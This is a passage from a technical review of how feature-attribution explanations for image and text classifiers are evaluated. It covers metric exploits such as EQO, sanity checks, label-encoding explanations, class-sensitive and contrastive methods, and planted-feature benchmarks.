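3. Average the five masks. A pixel that all five keep scores 1, and a pixel that only the largest keeps scores 0.2.

For a kept share $a$ of $d$ pixels, the mask $m_a$ minimises

$$-z_c(m_a \otimes x) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_i m_{a,i} - a\,d\Big|$$

where $z_c$ is the class logit, $m_a \otimes x$ is the masked photo and $\beta$ sets the penalty for keeping the wrong share. Each mask takes 100 gradient steps, with a new random colour as the replacement value at every step. Nothing requires the masks to be smooth.

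On 3,000 ImageNet photos with ResNet50, EQO reached an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for FG-VCE, the best standard method. But EQO had the worst deletion score of the 16 methods tested, 0.207, and its maps were fragmented. In a smaller test with VGG16, the largest connected region among the top 20% of pixels contained only 2.4% of those pixels.

A bad deletion score doesn't prove that anything is wrong, as the example of the bird's head and wing showed. Finding out whether the network processes EQO's masked photos differently from the originals requires looking inside the network.

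### Removing the channels behind the original prediction

The first check finds the channels that supported the original prediction, switches them off and measures how much of the insertion score survives. For ResNet50, Zhang and McMillan use the 2,048 channels of the last convolutional block:

1. Run the network on the original photo and record the class probability.
2. Set each channel to zero in turn, and leave off the one whose removal lowers the probability most.
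3. Repeat until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less.
4. Recalculate the insertion score with these channels off, and divide it by the ordinary insertion score.

The same channels are switched off for every attribution method. EQO kept 82% of its insertion score, compared with 38% to 46% for the main comparison methods. On VGG16, switching off the same number of random channels left about 99.5% of the score intact for nearly every method. The drop therefore depends on which channels are off, not just how many.

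Zhang and McMillan read the 82% as evidence of rerouting, but EQO maximises the logit, so it may instead activate the same channels more strongly. Suppose one class leads another by a margin of $A + B - 1.5$, where $A$ and $B$ are the activations of two channels. The original photo gives $A = 3$ and $B = 1$, for a probability of 0.92. Switching off $A$ lowers this to 0.38, so 41% remains. If a masked photo tripled both activations, switching off $A$ would leave a probability of 0.82, and 82% would remain. These percentages are close to the measured ones, even though the network uses the same channels in the same proportions in both cases.

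### Comparing activations

The second check helps distinguish the two explanations. It compares the network's activations on the masked photos with those on the original, using mean squared difference, which is sensitive to the activations' size, and cosine similarity, which depends only on their pattern.

In ResNet50's last block, EQO's squared difference was 1.494, compared with 0.817 for integrated gradients and 0.495 for Grad-CAM++. Its cosine similarity was 0.592. Zhang and McMillan describe this as lower than the comparison methods', but their table lists 0.485 for integrated gradients. EQO differs from the other methods mainly in how far the activations are from their original values, which fits the idea that it amplifies existing features.

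Some rerouting is also likely. The network rarely recognises the masked photos that integrated gradients produce, so their activations should look unfamiliar. It recognises EQO's photos very confidently, even though their activations match the original pattern less well than Grad-CAM++'s do (0.708). Scaling the activations back to their original overall size before switching off channels would show how much each explanation contributes.

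### Starting from a black image

In the third check, Zhang and McMillan run EQO on an all-black image instead of a photo, targeting each ImageNet class in turn except the one the network already predicts. EQO can still produce a pattern because its replacement value in this test is zero after the network's usual normalisation. That value corresponds to a greyish mean colour, so each pixel can take any shade between black and grey.

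ResNet50 predicted the requested class for 97.1% of the 999 targets. A black image contains no evidence for any of these classes, so the evidence must have come from the mask.

This is the clearest of the three results, but it shows only what the optimiser can do, not how much of the score on a real photo comes from drawing. The mask in this check can also blend each pixel with the background, whereas the standard insertion test either keeps a pixel or replaces it entirely. Zhang and McMillan report the check only for EQO and its variants, so there is no comparison with Grad-CAM or RISE.

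### What ClipGrad recovers and what it costs

The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, filters the gradient as it passes back through the network's layers. The stricter version, value matching, blocks any update that would move an activation further from its value on the original photo. If a unit's activation was originally 2 and is now 2.5, the optimiser may lower it but not raise it. The looser version, inactivated binary matching, only stops the optimiser from raising the activations of units that were inactive on the original photo. Neither version changes the network's weights or clamps its activations.

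The results for ResNet50 on ImageNet are:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower) | Score surviving ablation (lower) | Squared difference (lower) | Black-image hits (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO without ClipGrad | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% | 1.494 | 97.1% |
| EQO, binary matching | 0.626 | 0.093 | 46% | 0.415 | 0.1% |
| EQO, value matching | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% | 0.412 | 0.1% |
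| FG-VCE | 0.566 | 0.149 | 46% | 0.540 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% | 0.505 | not tested |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38% | 0.588 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 34% | 0.817 | not tested |

ClipGrad loses most of EQO's lead on insertion, but both versions still beat the standard methods here, and both improve deletion. On bird photos with VGG16, however, value matching scored 0.724 on insertion, slightly below Grad-CAM's 0.728. The squared difference is weak evidence for ClipGrad, because ClipGrad works by keeping activations near their original values.

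A method can pass one check and fail another. A third version of ClipGrad only stops activations from falling below their original values. On VGG16, it kept 42% of its insertion score after the ablation, which looks normal, but it produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time.

The ablation check works less well on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. This network has no convolutional channels to switch off, so Zhang and McMillan mask the image patches that supported the original prediction. Unconstrained EQO kept 45% of its score and value matching kept 40%, but two established methods, AttnLRP and SLOC, kept 47% and 46%, so they look slightly worse than unconstrained EQO by this measure. The black-image check still separated the two versions of EQO clearly, at 99.5% and 0.1%.

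Zhang and McMillan state several other limits. The ablation can rank methods but can't certify one, because no threshold defines when a surviving score is unacceptable. Setting channels to zero can itself create unnatural activations, and replacing them with their mean sometimes gave ratios above 100%. They demonstrated the exploit only for single-label image classification, with solid colours, zero or blur as the replacement. Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels, as ROAD does, might limit the exploit.

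It is also unclear how far the result extends to other methods that optimise insertion, such as Ra-NEM. Ra-NEM's network predicts a ranking in one pass, so it can't adjust a pattern to each photo as EQO does. This may protect it from the same problem, but Møller and colleagues did not check the internal pathways behind its scores. For text, Zhou and Shah's rank-noise test of beam search shows only whether a score depends on one exact order.

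### Randomising the network's weights

An attribution can also look convincing while depending very little on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test for this by replacing the network's weights with random values, layer by layer, from output to input. They recalculate the map after each replacement and compare it with the original. A map that stays the same can't explain what the network learned.

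The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized, so both methods passed the test. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

Integrated gradients maps still looked like the original bird after researchers randomized the weights in several blocks of an Inception network. The rank correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they included them. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input's shape remains visible in the map whatever the weights are. For example, the black background of a handwritten digit scores zero under any weights.

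In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the training labels and train a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If an explanation looks the same for this network as for one trained on the real labels, it reveals nothing about how images relate to labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM explanations changed in this test too, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

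Later work makes it hard to use weight randomisation for ranking methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did poorly on it but clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients when the evaluator blurred the top regions of a photo. They give two reasons:

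- Noise helps a map pass. The usual similarity measure depends on how two maps vary together, so maps of unrelated random noise get nearly the best possible result.
- Random weights don't erase everything. ResNet's skip connections carry signals around the randomised layer, and regions with strong activations tend to remain influential. If one group of units is five times as active as another of the same size and its random weights give it a positive total, the weaker group contributes more only about 6% of the time.

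A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure. Several of these researchers helped develop relevance propagation, one of the methods that score poorly on the test, but the point about noise still holds. They recommend using the test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to compare methods that pass.

The choice of task also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version of the test with two objects in each image, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both pass this version because their maps highlight the relevant object and differ from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results can depend on how the random weights are drawn, although Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with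 two different distributions.

Weight randomisation is unlikely to catch rerouting. EQO fits its masks to one network's weights, so different weights should give a different map even if the original one exploited the network. The rank correlation between Ra-NEM's maps before and after randomisation was only 0.051, which counts as a pass. But Ra-NEM takes the classifier's activations as its input, so a change in the map is expected and doesn't show that the original ranking was right.

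### Explanations that encode the label

An explanation method can also score well by encoding the label in its choice of features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) demonstrates this with L2X, which trains two networks together. A selector takes the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor infers the label from those features alone. L2X classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel per image.

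No single pixel contains that much information. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the class in the pixel's position, for instance one position for every 3 and another for every 7, and the predictor had learned to infer the class from that position.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition, under which an explanation encodes the label if knowing *which* features it selected helps to predict the label even when you already know their values. This can happen without an arbitrary code. Suppose, for example, that a troponin test, which detects heart injury, determines which of two images matters for a patient with chest pain. The outcome follows the heart scan 90% of the time if troponin is abnormal, and the chest X-ray 90% of the time if it is normal. The three test results are independent,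 and each is equally likely to be good or bad.

An explanation that shows only the relevant image depends on the troponin result without showing it, even though it looks reasonable. A bad heart scan alone implies a bad outcome with a probability of 70%, because the scan is irrelevant half the time. But someone who knows how the explanation was chosen can infer from the scan's presence that troponin was abnormal, which raises the probability to 90%.

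Retraining doesn't expose this. ROAR removes the selected image and trains a new model on the rest. The new model can do no better than guess, so the explanation gets the best possible score. A model retrained on only the selected image would learn the code and reach 90% accuracy.

Jethani and colleagues' alternative, EVAL-X, trains the evaluating model on *random* subsets of features, so the choice of features carries no information during training. The score is the average log probability of the correct label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) describes a similar evaluator for scoring ordinary attributions by their top features. In the medical example, an ideal EVAL-X model gives these scores:

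| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X score (higher is better) | Encodes the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Troponin only | −0.693 | no |
| Heart scan only, for every patient | −0.611 | no |
| Whichever image is relevant | −0.441 | yes |
| Troponin and the relevant image | −0.325 | no |

The explanation with the highest EVAL-X score overall includes troponin and does not encode. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But if the explanation may show only one feature, the encoding one scores highest. People usually want short explanations, so this limitation matters in practice. Puli and colleagues' score, STRIPE-X, ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. It builds on a measure of how much information the selection gives about the label beyond the selected values. This measure is about 0.10 for the third row and zero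 for the others.

Explanations can encode the predicted label even more easily in text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an explanation method whose only information about the model is its predicted label for a film review. The method picks the words most typical of that label. For explanations of 10 to 100 words, EVAL-X's accuracy never fell far enough to flag them. The selected words do predict the label, but the method doesn't check whether the model used them.

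Methods such as Ra-NEM and Learn to Rank keep the classifier fixed while the explainer trains, so the two networks do not develop a shared code. Explanations written by a language model lack this safeguard. Puli and colleagues asked a language model to explain the sentiment of film reviews without encoding the label, but STRIPE-X still detected encoding in its explanations.

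## Changing the class that is explained

An attribution explains the score of one class, so it should usually change when someone explains a different class. The size of this change is the method's class sensitivity. The expected size depends on the number of classes and on whether the score is a logit or a probability.

### Two classes

With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount:

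$$\frac{\partial P_2}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{\partial P_1}{\partial x_i}, \qquad P_2(x)-P_2(x_{\setminus i}) = -\big(P_1(x)-P_1(x_{\setminus i})\big)$$

Gradient and occlusion scores therefore only change sign. In the three-word review, explaining "negative" instead of "positive" reverses occlusion's ranking of the words. Comprehensiveness also changes sign, so the word order that scores best for "positive" scores worst for "negative".

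In a two-class model, a map of absolute values, such as Simonyan and colleagues' gradient map, is identical for both classes when computed from their probabilities. The map still shows which features affect the choice, though not in which direction, so the match is not an error. The two logits, however, can respond to different features, because only their difference determines the probabilities.

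### Why logits and probabilities give different explanations

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives $\log P_t = z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ for the explained class $t$. Differentiating this and multiplying by $P_t$ gives

$$\nabla P_t = P_t\Big(\nabla z_t - \sum_j P_j \nabla z_j\Big)$$

The gradient of the logit, $\nabla z_t$, involves class $t$ alone. The gradient of the probability subtracts the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by probability. That average includes class $t$ itself, and collecting its terms gives

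$$\nabla P_t = P_t(1-P_t)\Big(\nabla z_t - \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{P_j}{1-P_t}\,\nabla z_j\Big)$$

An explanation of a class's probability already compares that class with the others, giving the most weight to the most likely of them. Its overall scale shrinks towards zero when the class is almost certain or almost impossible, so a comparison of maps for a likely and an unlikely class should use a measure that ignores scale, such as correlation.

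Logits avoid the shrinking, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a network adds the photo's average brightness to each of its logits, for example, every logit map gives credit to bright pixels, even though brightness added this way never affects a prediction.

### An example with three classes

Suppose a linear classifier sorts texts into dog, cat and car, and reads a text that contains "fur", "bark" and "whiskers" once each. The first three columns of numbers are the weights, which are also the logit gradients:

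| Word | Dog | Cat | Car | Dog against cat | Dog against car | Gradient of dog's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.01 |
| bark | 3 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 |
| whiskers | −1 | 3 | 0 | −4 | −1 | −0.99 |

The logits are 4, 4 and 0, so dog and cat each have a probability of 0.495 and car has 0.009. The top two words are "bark" and "fur" for dog, and "whiskers" and "fur" for cat. The lists share one word out of two, which is correct because "fur" raises both logits. "Fur" scores 0 in the column for dog against cat because it doesn't help distinguish a dog from a cat, though it does help distinguish a dog from a car.

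The gradient of dog's probability has nearly the same proportions as the gradient for dog against cat, because cat is the only other class with a substantial probability here. "Fur" still ranks second, with a score of 0.01, and the same happens for cat, so the top-two lists again overlap by half. Ranking by absolute value puts "bark" and "whiskers" in both lists, so they overlap completely, even though each word has opposite effects on the two classes.

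### Comparing the maps for two classes

The simplest test of class sensitivity correlates a method's maps for two different classes on the same input. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, used the maps for the most likely and the least likely class, which should share little evidence. They tested ResNet50 and VGG16 on two collections of everyday photos. Guided backpropagation had an average correlation of 0.99, so changing the class made almost no difference to its maps.

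Li and colleagues warn that a low correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Two maps of unrelated noise would pass this test, as they would pass weight randomisation. A negative correlation isn't necessarily a sign of a good explanation either. RISE averaged −0.239, and in one example its maps for "cat" and "bed" highlighted complementary regions. If the scores are softmax probabilities, this can happen simply because they sum to one, so hiding the cat leaves more probability for the other classes.

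A large average distance between the maps for two classes can also be misleading. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) explained VGG19's outputs for the same two randomly chosen classes on 1,000 ImageNet photos. With deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of relevance propagation, the two maps were fairly far apart on average. But on individual photos, either the maps were almost identical or one was blank because its class had a negative logit. The blank maps produced the large average, so they are worth counting separately.

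For text, *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) correlated the word rankings for two classes, using BERT on four sets of reviews. Raw attention weights necessarily had a correlation of 1.00, because they don't depend on which class is explained. Ranking words by the gradient of the attention weights gave a correlation below 0.05, which passes the test.

Yet the attention gradients were much worse than raw attention at identifying the words the model used. On Amazon reviews, removing words starting from the top of their ranking gave a summary score of 0.061 for the drop in probability, compared with 0.424 for raw attention. Starting from the bottom gave 0.636, so the ranking was nearly reversed. A class-sensitivity test can expose a method that ignores the class, but passing it is little evidence that a method is right.

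### Overlap among the top pixels

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compare only the top 5% of pixels for the two likeliest classes. The overlap is the share of these pixels that the two maps have in common. A method passes on a given network if a statistical test (the one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test) shows that the median overlap is below 50%. They drew 1,000 ImageNet photos for each network, kept those it classified correctly, and tested five versions of class activation maps along with CASE, their own method:

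| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet50 | VGG19 | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, last normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

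The last two columns come from the same network. Four methods passed or failed depending only on which layer supplied the activations. DenseNet's last convolutional layer had fewer than 20 active channels per class on average, compared with about 1,050 in the normalisation layer just before the classifier. Williamson and colleagues suggest that the few active channels are specific to each class, and that this makes the maps differ between classes.

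The pass mark is lenient. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only 5%, so a method with a median overlap of 45%, nine times the chance level, still passes. With hundreds of photos, a median slightly below 50% can also produce a tiny p-value, so the median would be more informative than a pass or fail. A method can also pass with useless maps. On ResNet50, Score-CAM passed, but in the examples shown, its maps for the two classes often looked identical or were missing.

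### Generating evidence for one class only

With natural photos, nobody knows whether the network uses different features for the two classes. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by generating the features. They start with an image of random noise and optimise a patch of pixels until the network responds to it with class $a$. The optimisation also penalises any effect of the patch on class $b$.

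In the double-feature test, a second patch does the same for class $b$. The explanation should move from patch $A$ to patch $B$ when the explained class changes from $a$ to $b$. If $\phi^a$ and $\phi^b$ are the two maps, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in A \cup B} \min(\phi^a_i, \phi^b_i)}{\sum_{i \in A} \phi^a_i + \sum_{i \in B} \phi^b_i}$$

This is 1 if the maps are identical and 0 if each map highlights only its own patch.

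The single-feature test has only patch $A$, so the map for class $b$ should ignore it. For each map, Khakzar and colleagues divide the average attribution inside the patch by the average outside, then correlate this ratio between the two classes over many images. Lower is better on both tests, and on Li and colleagues' correlation:

| Method | Likeliest and least likely class | Double feature | Single feature |
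|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| Information bottleneck | not tested | 0.191 | 0.295 |
| Smooth mask (Fong and colleagues) | not tested | 0.039 | 0.759 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.516 | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| Gradient | 0.461 | 0.469 | 0.684 |
| Grad-CAM++ | not tested | 0.469 | 0.845 |
| DeepSHAP | not tested | 0.507 | 0.934 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.990 | 0.555 | 0.979 |
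| FullGrad | not tested | 0.931 | 0.951 |

The information bottleneck method adds noise to internal activations and keeps the smallest region that preserves the prediction. DeepSHAP approximates SHAP with a backward pass, and FullGrad combines gradients and bias terms from every layer.

The smooth mask did best with two patches and much worse with one. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that methods based on removing features select the only predictive region they can find, even if it predicts another class. A mask with a fixed area also must cover some part of the image, so it can't indicate that the image contains no evidence for the class. The layer mattered again, as Grad-CAM++ scored 0.977 on the double-feature test when applied to the first block of a ResNet and 0.469 when applied to the last.

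However, the single-feature score can be poor even when the maps for class $b$ almost ignore the patch. For example, if the ratios in three images are 10, 12 and 14 for class $a$, and 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 for class $b$, the correlation is 1, the worst possible result. The average ratio for class $b$ would be a more direct test.

### When two classes share evidence

Grad-CAM did very well on the generated patches and on the comparison with the least likely class, but failed the top-pixel test on three of four networks. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two most likely classes for a photo are often similar, such as two breeds of dog, and much of what raises one logit also raises the other.

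In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) break down a ResNet50's internal activations into ten recurring visual patterns, or concepts, for each class. Several of the concepts that matter most for "beagle" also strongly raise the logit for "English foxhound", so their effects partly cancel when the two classes are compared. The same concepts favour "beagle" more clearly when it is compared with "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed the network confuses with beagles less often.

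A correct logit map for "beagle" should therefore overlap heavily with one for "English foxhound", so a metric that penalises this overlap gives worse scores to methods that describe the network accurately.

An evaluator can check whether an overlap is legitimate by removing the shared region and recording both logits. If both fall, the network uses the region for both classes. If only one falls, the map for the other class is probably wrong. In the dog and cat example, removing "fur" lowers both logits by 2, so it belongs in both lists. Running the test on a distant class as well as the nearest rival also helps, because a map that stays the same for "beagle" and "fire engine" is much harder to defend than one that stays the same for two similar classes.

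### Subtracting one class from another

Someone who asks why the network chose "beagle" and not "foxhound" doesn't want the shared evidence at all. A contrastive explanation accounts for the margin between the two classes:

$$M_{a,b}(x) = z_a(x) - z_b(x) = \log\frac{P_a(x)}{P_b(x)}$$

The second form gives the margin from probabilities alone. It also cancels anything the network adds equally to every logit, such as brightness in the earlier example.

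With gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values, you can explain the margin by computing a logit map for each class with the same settings and subtracting one from the other. This doesn't work with maps of absolute values, or with Grad-CAM maps whose negative values have been set to zero, because both have lost information needed for the subtraction.

Wang and Wang (2022) compare a class with all its rivals at once. Their class-contrastive back-propagation takes the average of the rivals' maps, weighted by the rivals' probabilities, and subtracts it from the class's own map, as the second softmax formula does for gradients. In the three-class example, cat gets 98% of the weight and car 2%, so "fur" scores 0.04, "bark" 3.98 and "whiskers" −3.95. The method is convenient when nobody has a particular rival in mind, but the comparison changes between inputs as the rivals' probabilities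 change.

Contrastive relevance propagation, which Gu, Yang and Tresp introduced in 2018, compares the relevance map for one class with those for reference classes. A related method, contrastive excitation backpropagation, creates an artificial opposite of the class by reversing the signs of its weights, then subtracts the opposite's map from the class's map. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.226 between its maps for the most likely and least likely classes.

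The artificial class "not dog" isn't equivalent to a rival class such as "cat", though. Excitation backpropagation passes credit only through positive weights, so in the example "dog" gives 0.4 to "fur" and 0.6 to "bark", while "not dog" gives everything to "whiskers". Subtracting the second signal from the first leaves "fur" with 0.4, although fur doesn't help tell a dog from a cat. In a deep network, the subtraction can also cancel credit at internal units that both signals pass through, but this small example has no such units.

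### CASE and Contrast-CAT

CASE modifies Grad-CAM. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the explained class and averages their gradients. If $\gamma$ is the gradient of the explained class and $\bar\gamma$ is this average, CASE removes the part of $\gamma$ that points in the same direction as $\bar\gamma$:

$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\langle \gamma, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

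It then builds the map from the activations much as Grad-CAM does. Using one, five or ten confused classes made little difference.

This step removes a shared direction. Williamson and colleagues describe it as removing shared evidence, but the two aren't always the same. With the three words, and cat as the only confused class, the two gradients are (2, 3, −1) and (2, −1, 3). Their inner product is −2, so the formula adds a seventh of cat's gradient instead of subtracting, and the score of "fur" rises from 2 to 2.29. Plain subtraction would have given 0. In a real network, the gradients of easily confused classes may be more alike, and CASE would then reduce the shared part. A comparison with plain subtraction would still have been useful, since all five methods that Williamson and colleagues compared CASE with explain one class at a time.

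Contrast-CAT applies a different kind of contrast to text. It compares the internal activations for a text with those for reference texts that the model gives a probability below 0.001 for the explained class:

1. For each word and layer, subtract the reference text's activation from the word's own.
2. Multiply the difference by the gradient of the class score, weight it by the attention the word receives, and add up the layers.
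3. Repeat this with 30 reference texts to get 30 maps.
4. Remove each map's top words one at a time and measure the average drop in the class probability.
5. Average the maps whose drop is at least one standard deviation above the mean.

On Amazon reviews, Contrast-CAT scored 0.703 when the top words were removed first, while the next best method scored 0.560. It also led on the other three datasets. This is less surprising because its fourth and fifth steps select maps using almost the same test that Han and colleagues use to compare the methods, and the other methods had no such selection.

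The score fell to 0.144 when the reference texts came from the same class as the review, and to 0.513 when they were random, which is a better sign that the contrast matters. But each of the four review datasets has only two classes, so explaining "positive" already means explaining it against "negative". These results therefore don't show how well the method distinguishes one rival class from several others.

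### Finding a change that leads to a named class

The robustness score measures the smallest change that flips the prediction to any other class. Hsieh and colleagues also define a targeted version, which requires the prediction to become a chosen class $t$:

$$\epsilon_{S,t} = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad g(x+\delta) = t \ \text{ and } \ \delta_i = 0 \text{ for all } i \notin S$$

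The ordinary score is the smallest of these over all the other classes. It can therefore compare the prediction with different classes for different feature sets, and readers can't tell from the score alone which class was used.

On a handwritten 7, the targeted explanation against 9 highlights the gap at the upper left, and the one against 2 highlights the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would turn the 7 into a 2. These explanations make sense and clearly depend on the target, but Hsieh and colleagues show only a few digits and report no score for the explanations.

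The targeted score isn't just another way to measure the margin, because the target has to overtake every class and not only the original one. Suppose the text in the three-class example contains "fur" and "bark" but not "whiskers", so the logits are 5 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for car. Treat each word's value as a number that can change freely. The smallest changes to a single word that make cat or car the top class are:

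| Word that may change | Dog becomes cat | Dog becomes car |
|---|---|---|
| fur | impossible | 2.5 |
| bark | 1 | impossible |
| whiskers | 1 | impossible |

Lowering "bark" far enough puts car ahead of dog, but by then cat is ahead of both. The margin between dog and car gives "bark" the highest score, while the targeted score gives a score only to "fur". The margin is better for finding what favours dog over car in this text, and the targeted score is better for finding what would have to change for the classifier to predict "car".

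### Testing a contrastive explanation

An ordinary deletion test measures the wrong quantity for these explanations. Williamson and colleagues removed the top 5% of pixels and recorded how far the predicted class's probability fell. On ResNet50, all six methods scored between 0.134 and 0.141. On VGG19, CASE scored 0.132, significantly less than LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147). (The paper also lists Grad-CAM++ as better than CASE on VGG19, but its table gives Grad-CAM++ only 0.102.) They point out that removing evidence shared by two classes can lower the probability more than removing the features that distinguish them. So a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that CASE failed to find the distinguishing features.

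The test needs the margin as its score, and both classes have to stay fixed throughout:

1. Record the margin for the intact input and for one made entirely of the replacement value. If the replacement strongly favours one of the two classes, choose another.
2. Remove the features with positive scores, highest first. The margin should fall.
3. Start again from the intact input and remove the features with negative scores, most negative first. The margin should rise.
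4. Repeat this with a random ranking and with an ordinary explanation of class $a$.

Positive and negative features need separate curves because their effects can cancel. In the text with all three words, the margin between dog and cat is 0. Removing "bark" lowers it to −4 and removing "whiskers" raises it to 4, but removing both leaves it at 0.

Visser and colleagues ran deletion tests of this kind on concepts instead of pixels. They applied integrated gradients to the margin and removed the top two concepts for each of 202 pairs of ImageNet classes. Removing these concepts changed the margin in the expected direction more than removing random ones did. The advantage over ordinary class importance was clearest for concepts that favour the rival class, which an explanation of "beagle" alone is unlikely to identify.

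The explanations for dog alone, dog against cat and dog against car all rank the words in the same order ("bark", "fur", "whiskers"), so no order-based metric can distinguish them. Infidelity can, if the evaluator calculates it with the margin between the two classes. When "fur" is removed, the explanation for dog alone predicts that the margin between dog and cat will drop by 2, and the explanation for dog against cat predicts no drop. The actual drop is 0, so the squared errors are 4 and 0.

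### Metrics that favour one class

The class can affect the metric as well as the explanation. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) built eight artificial two-class datasets. Every series has 150 time steps of noise with one pattern added at a random position: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend. The pattern has the same shape in both classes but is twice as strong, or twice as long, in the second.

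Baer and colleagues trained two kinds of network and explained the predicted class with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. One metric measured how well the most important time steps matched the location of the pattern. The other compared the effect of removing the most important steps first with that of removing the least important first. They grouped the results by true class, which was nearly always the same as the predicted class, except in one case where accuracy was only 72%.

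The two metrics usually favoured opposite classes. The match with the pattern's location was better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, while the removal score was better for the other class in six of eight. For individual series, the correlation between the two metrics ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. With sine waves of different strength, a ResNet and zero as the replacement value, occlusion scored as follows:

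| Metric (higher is better) | Weaker wave | Stronger wave |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the pattern's location | 0.308 | 0.681 |
| Removal score | 0.561 | 0.231 |

An average over both classes would hide this disagreement. It would also depend on how many series of each class are in the test set.

The sign reversal in two-class models may explain part of the location result. If a wave is evidence for the stronger class, it can be evidence against the weaker one, which is distinguished by a small wave. A correct attribution for the weaker class may then give the wave low or negative scores, and a metric that counts only high scores there as correct will rate the attribution lower.

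The removal result is harder to explain. In the four datasets where the patterns differ in length, the evaluators removed 30 steps from series with the short pattern and 60 from series with the long one, so the test differed between the two classes. But the effect also appeared with patterns of equal length. The networks may instead tend to classify altered series as the stronger class, which would make the weaker class's score easy to lower. An evaluator could check this by removing random steps from both classes and seeing whether the predictions shift towards one class.

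## Checking highlighted features against planted answers and human judgement

The metrics so far estimate which features matter by altering inputs and measuring how the model's output changes. An evaluator can also build a model that has to use a particular feature, then check whether the attribution ranks that feature highest. Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier came close to this, but in their 20 training photos both the animal and the snow predicted the label, so the classifier could have learned either, and they had to test it on more photos to find out which.

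### Making a model depend on a planted feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, remove this ambiguity by making the original features useless. For two classes, the procedure is:

1. Randomise the labels. Each input keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the other one.
2. Plant a feature that depends on the new label, such as a word or a watermark.
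3. Train a new model on the altered data.
4. Measure its accuracy on altered test data. Without the planted feature, no model can expect to do better than the larger of $r$ and $1-r$, which is 50% when $r$ = 0.5. Higher accuracy therefore means that the model uses the planted feature.
5. Compute attributions and check where the planted features rank.

On a small test set, a model can exceed the limit by luck. Guessing gets at least 60% of inputs right about one time in four with 20 inputs, but only about three times in 1,000 with 200 inputs.

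If $P$ is the set of planted features and $T_k$ is the set of top-k features, the usual score for a short list is precision. For heatmaps, Zhou and colleagues use the planted region's share of the total attribution:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|T_k \cap P|}{k}, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in P}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i}|\phi_i|}$$

The accuracy test checks whether the model uses the planted features as a group, not whether it uses each one. A model that recognises a watermark from one corner is as accurate as one that uses all of it, so a correct map can leave most of the watermark blank, but it should still put nearly all of its attribution somewhere inside the watermark.

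The planted region also has to include places where a feature could have appeared but didn't. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top of the photo and the other has one at the bottom. A model could recognise the second class by the empty top edge, and a correct attribution map would then highlight that edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count both edges as part of the planted region.

They also show what goes wrong without the first step. An earlier benchmark placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that predicted the label perfectly, and treated the background as the correct feature to highlight. A model they trained on that data could classify the photos from the animal alone. They raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), where a pasted object predicts the label but the model could rely on the background instead.

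### Planted words

Zhou and Shah applied the procedure to film reviews with fully random labels. They planted words in three ways:

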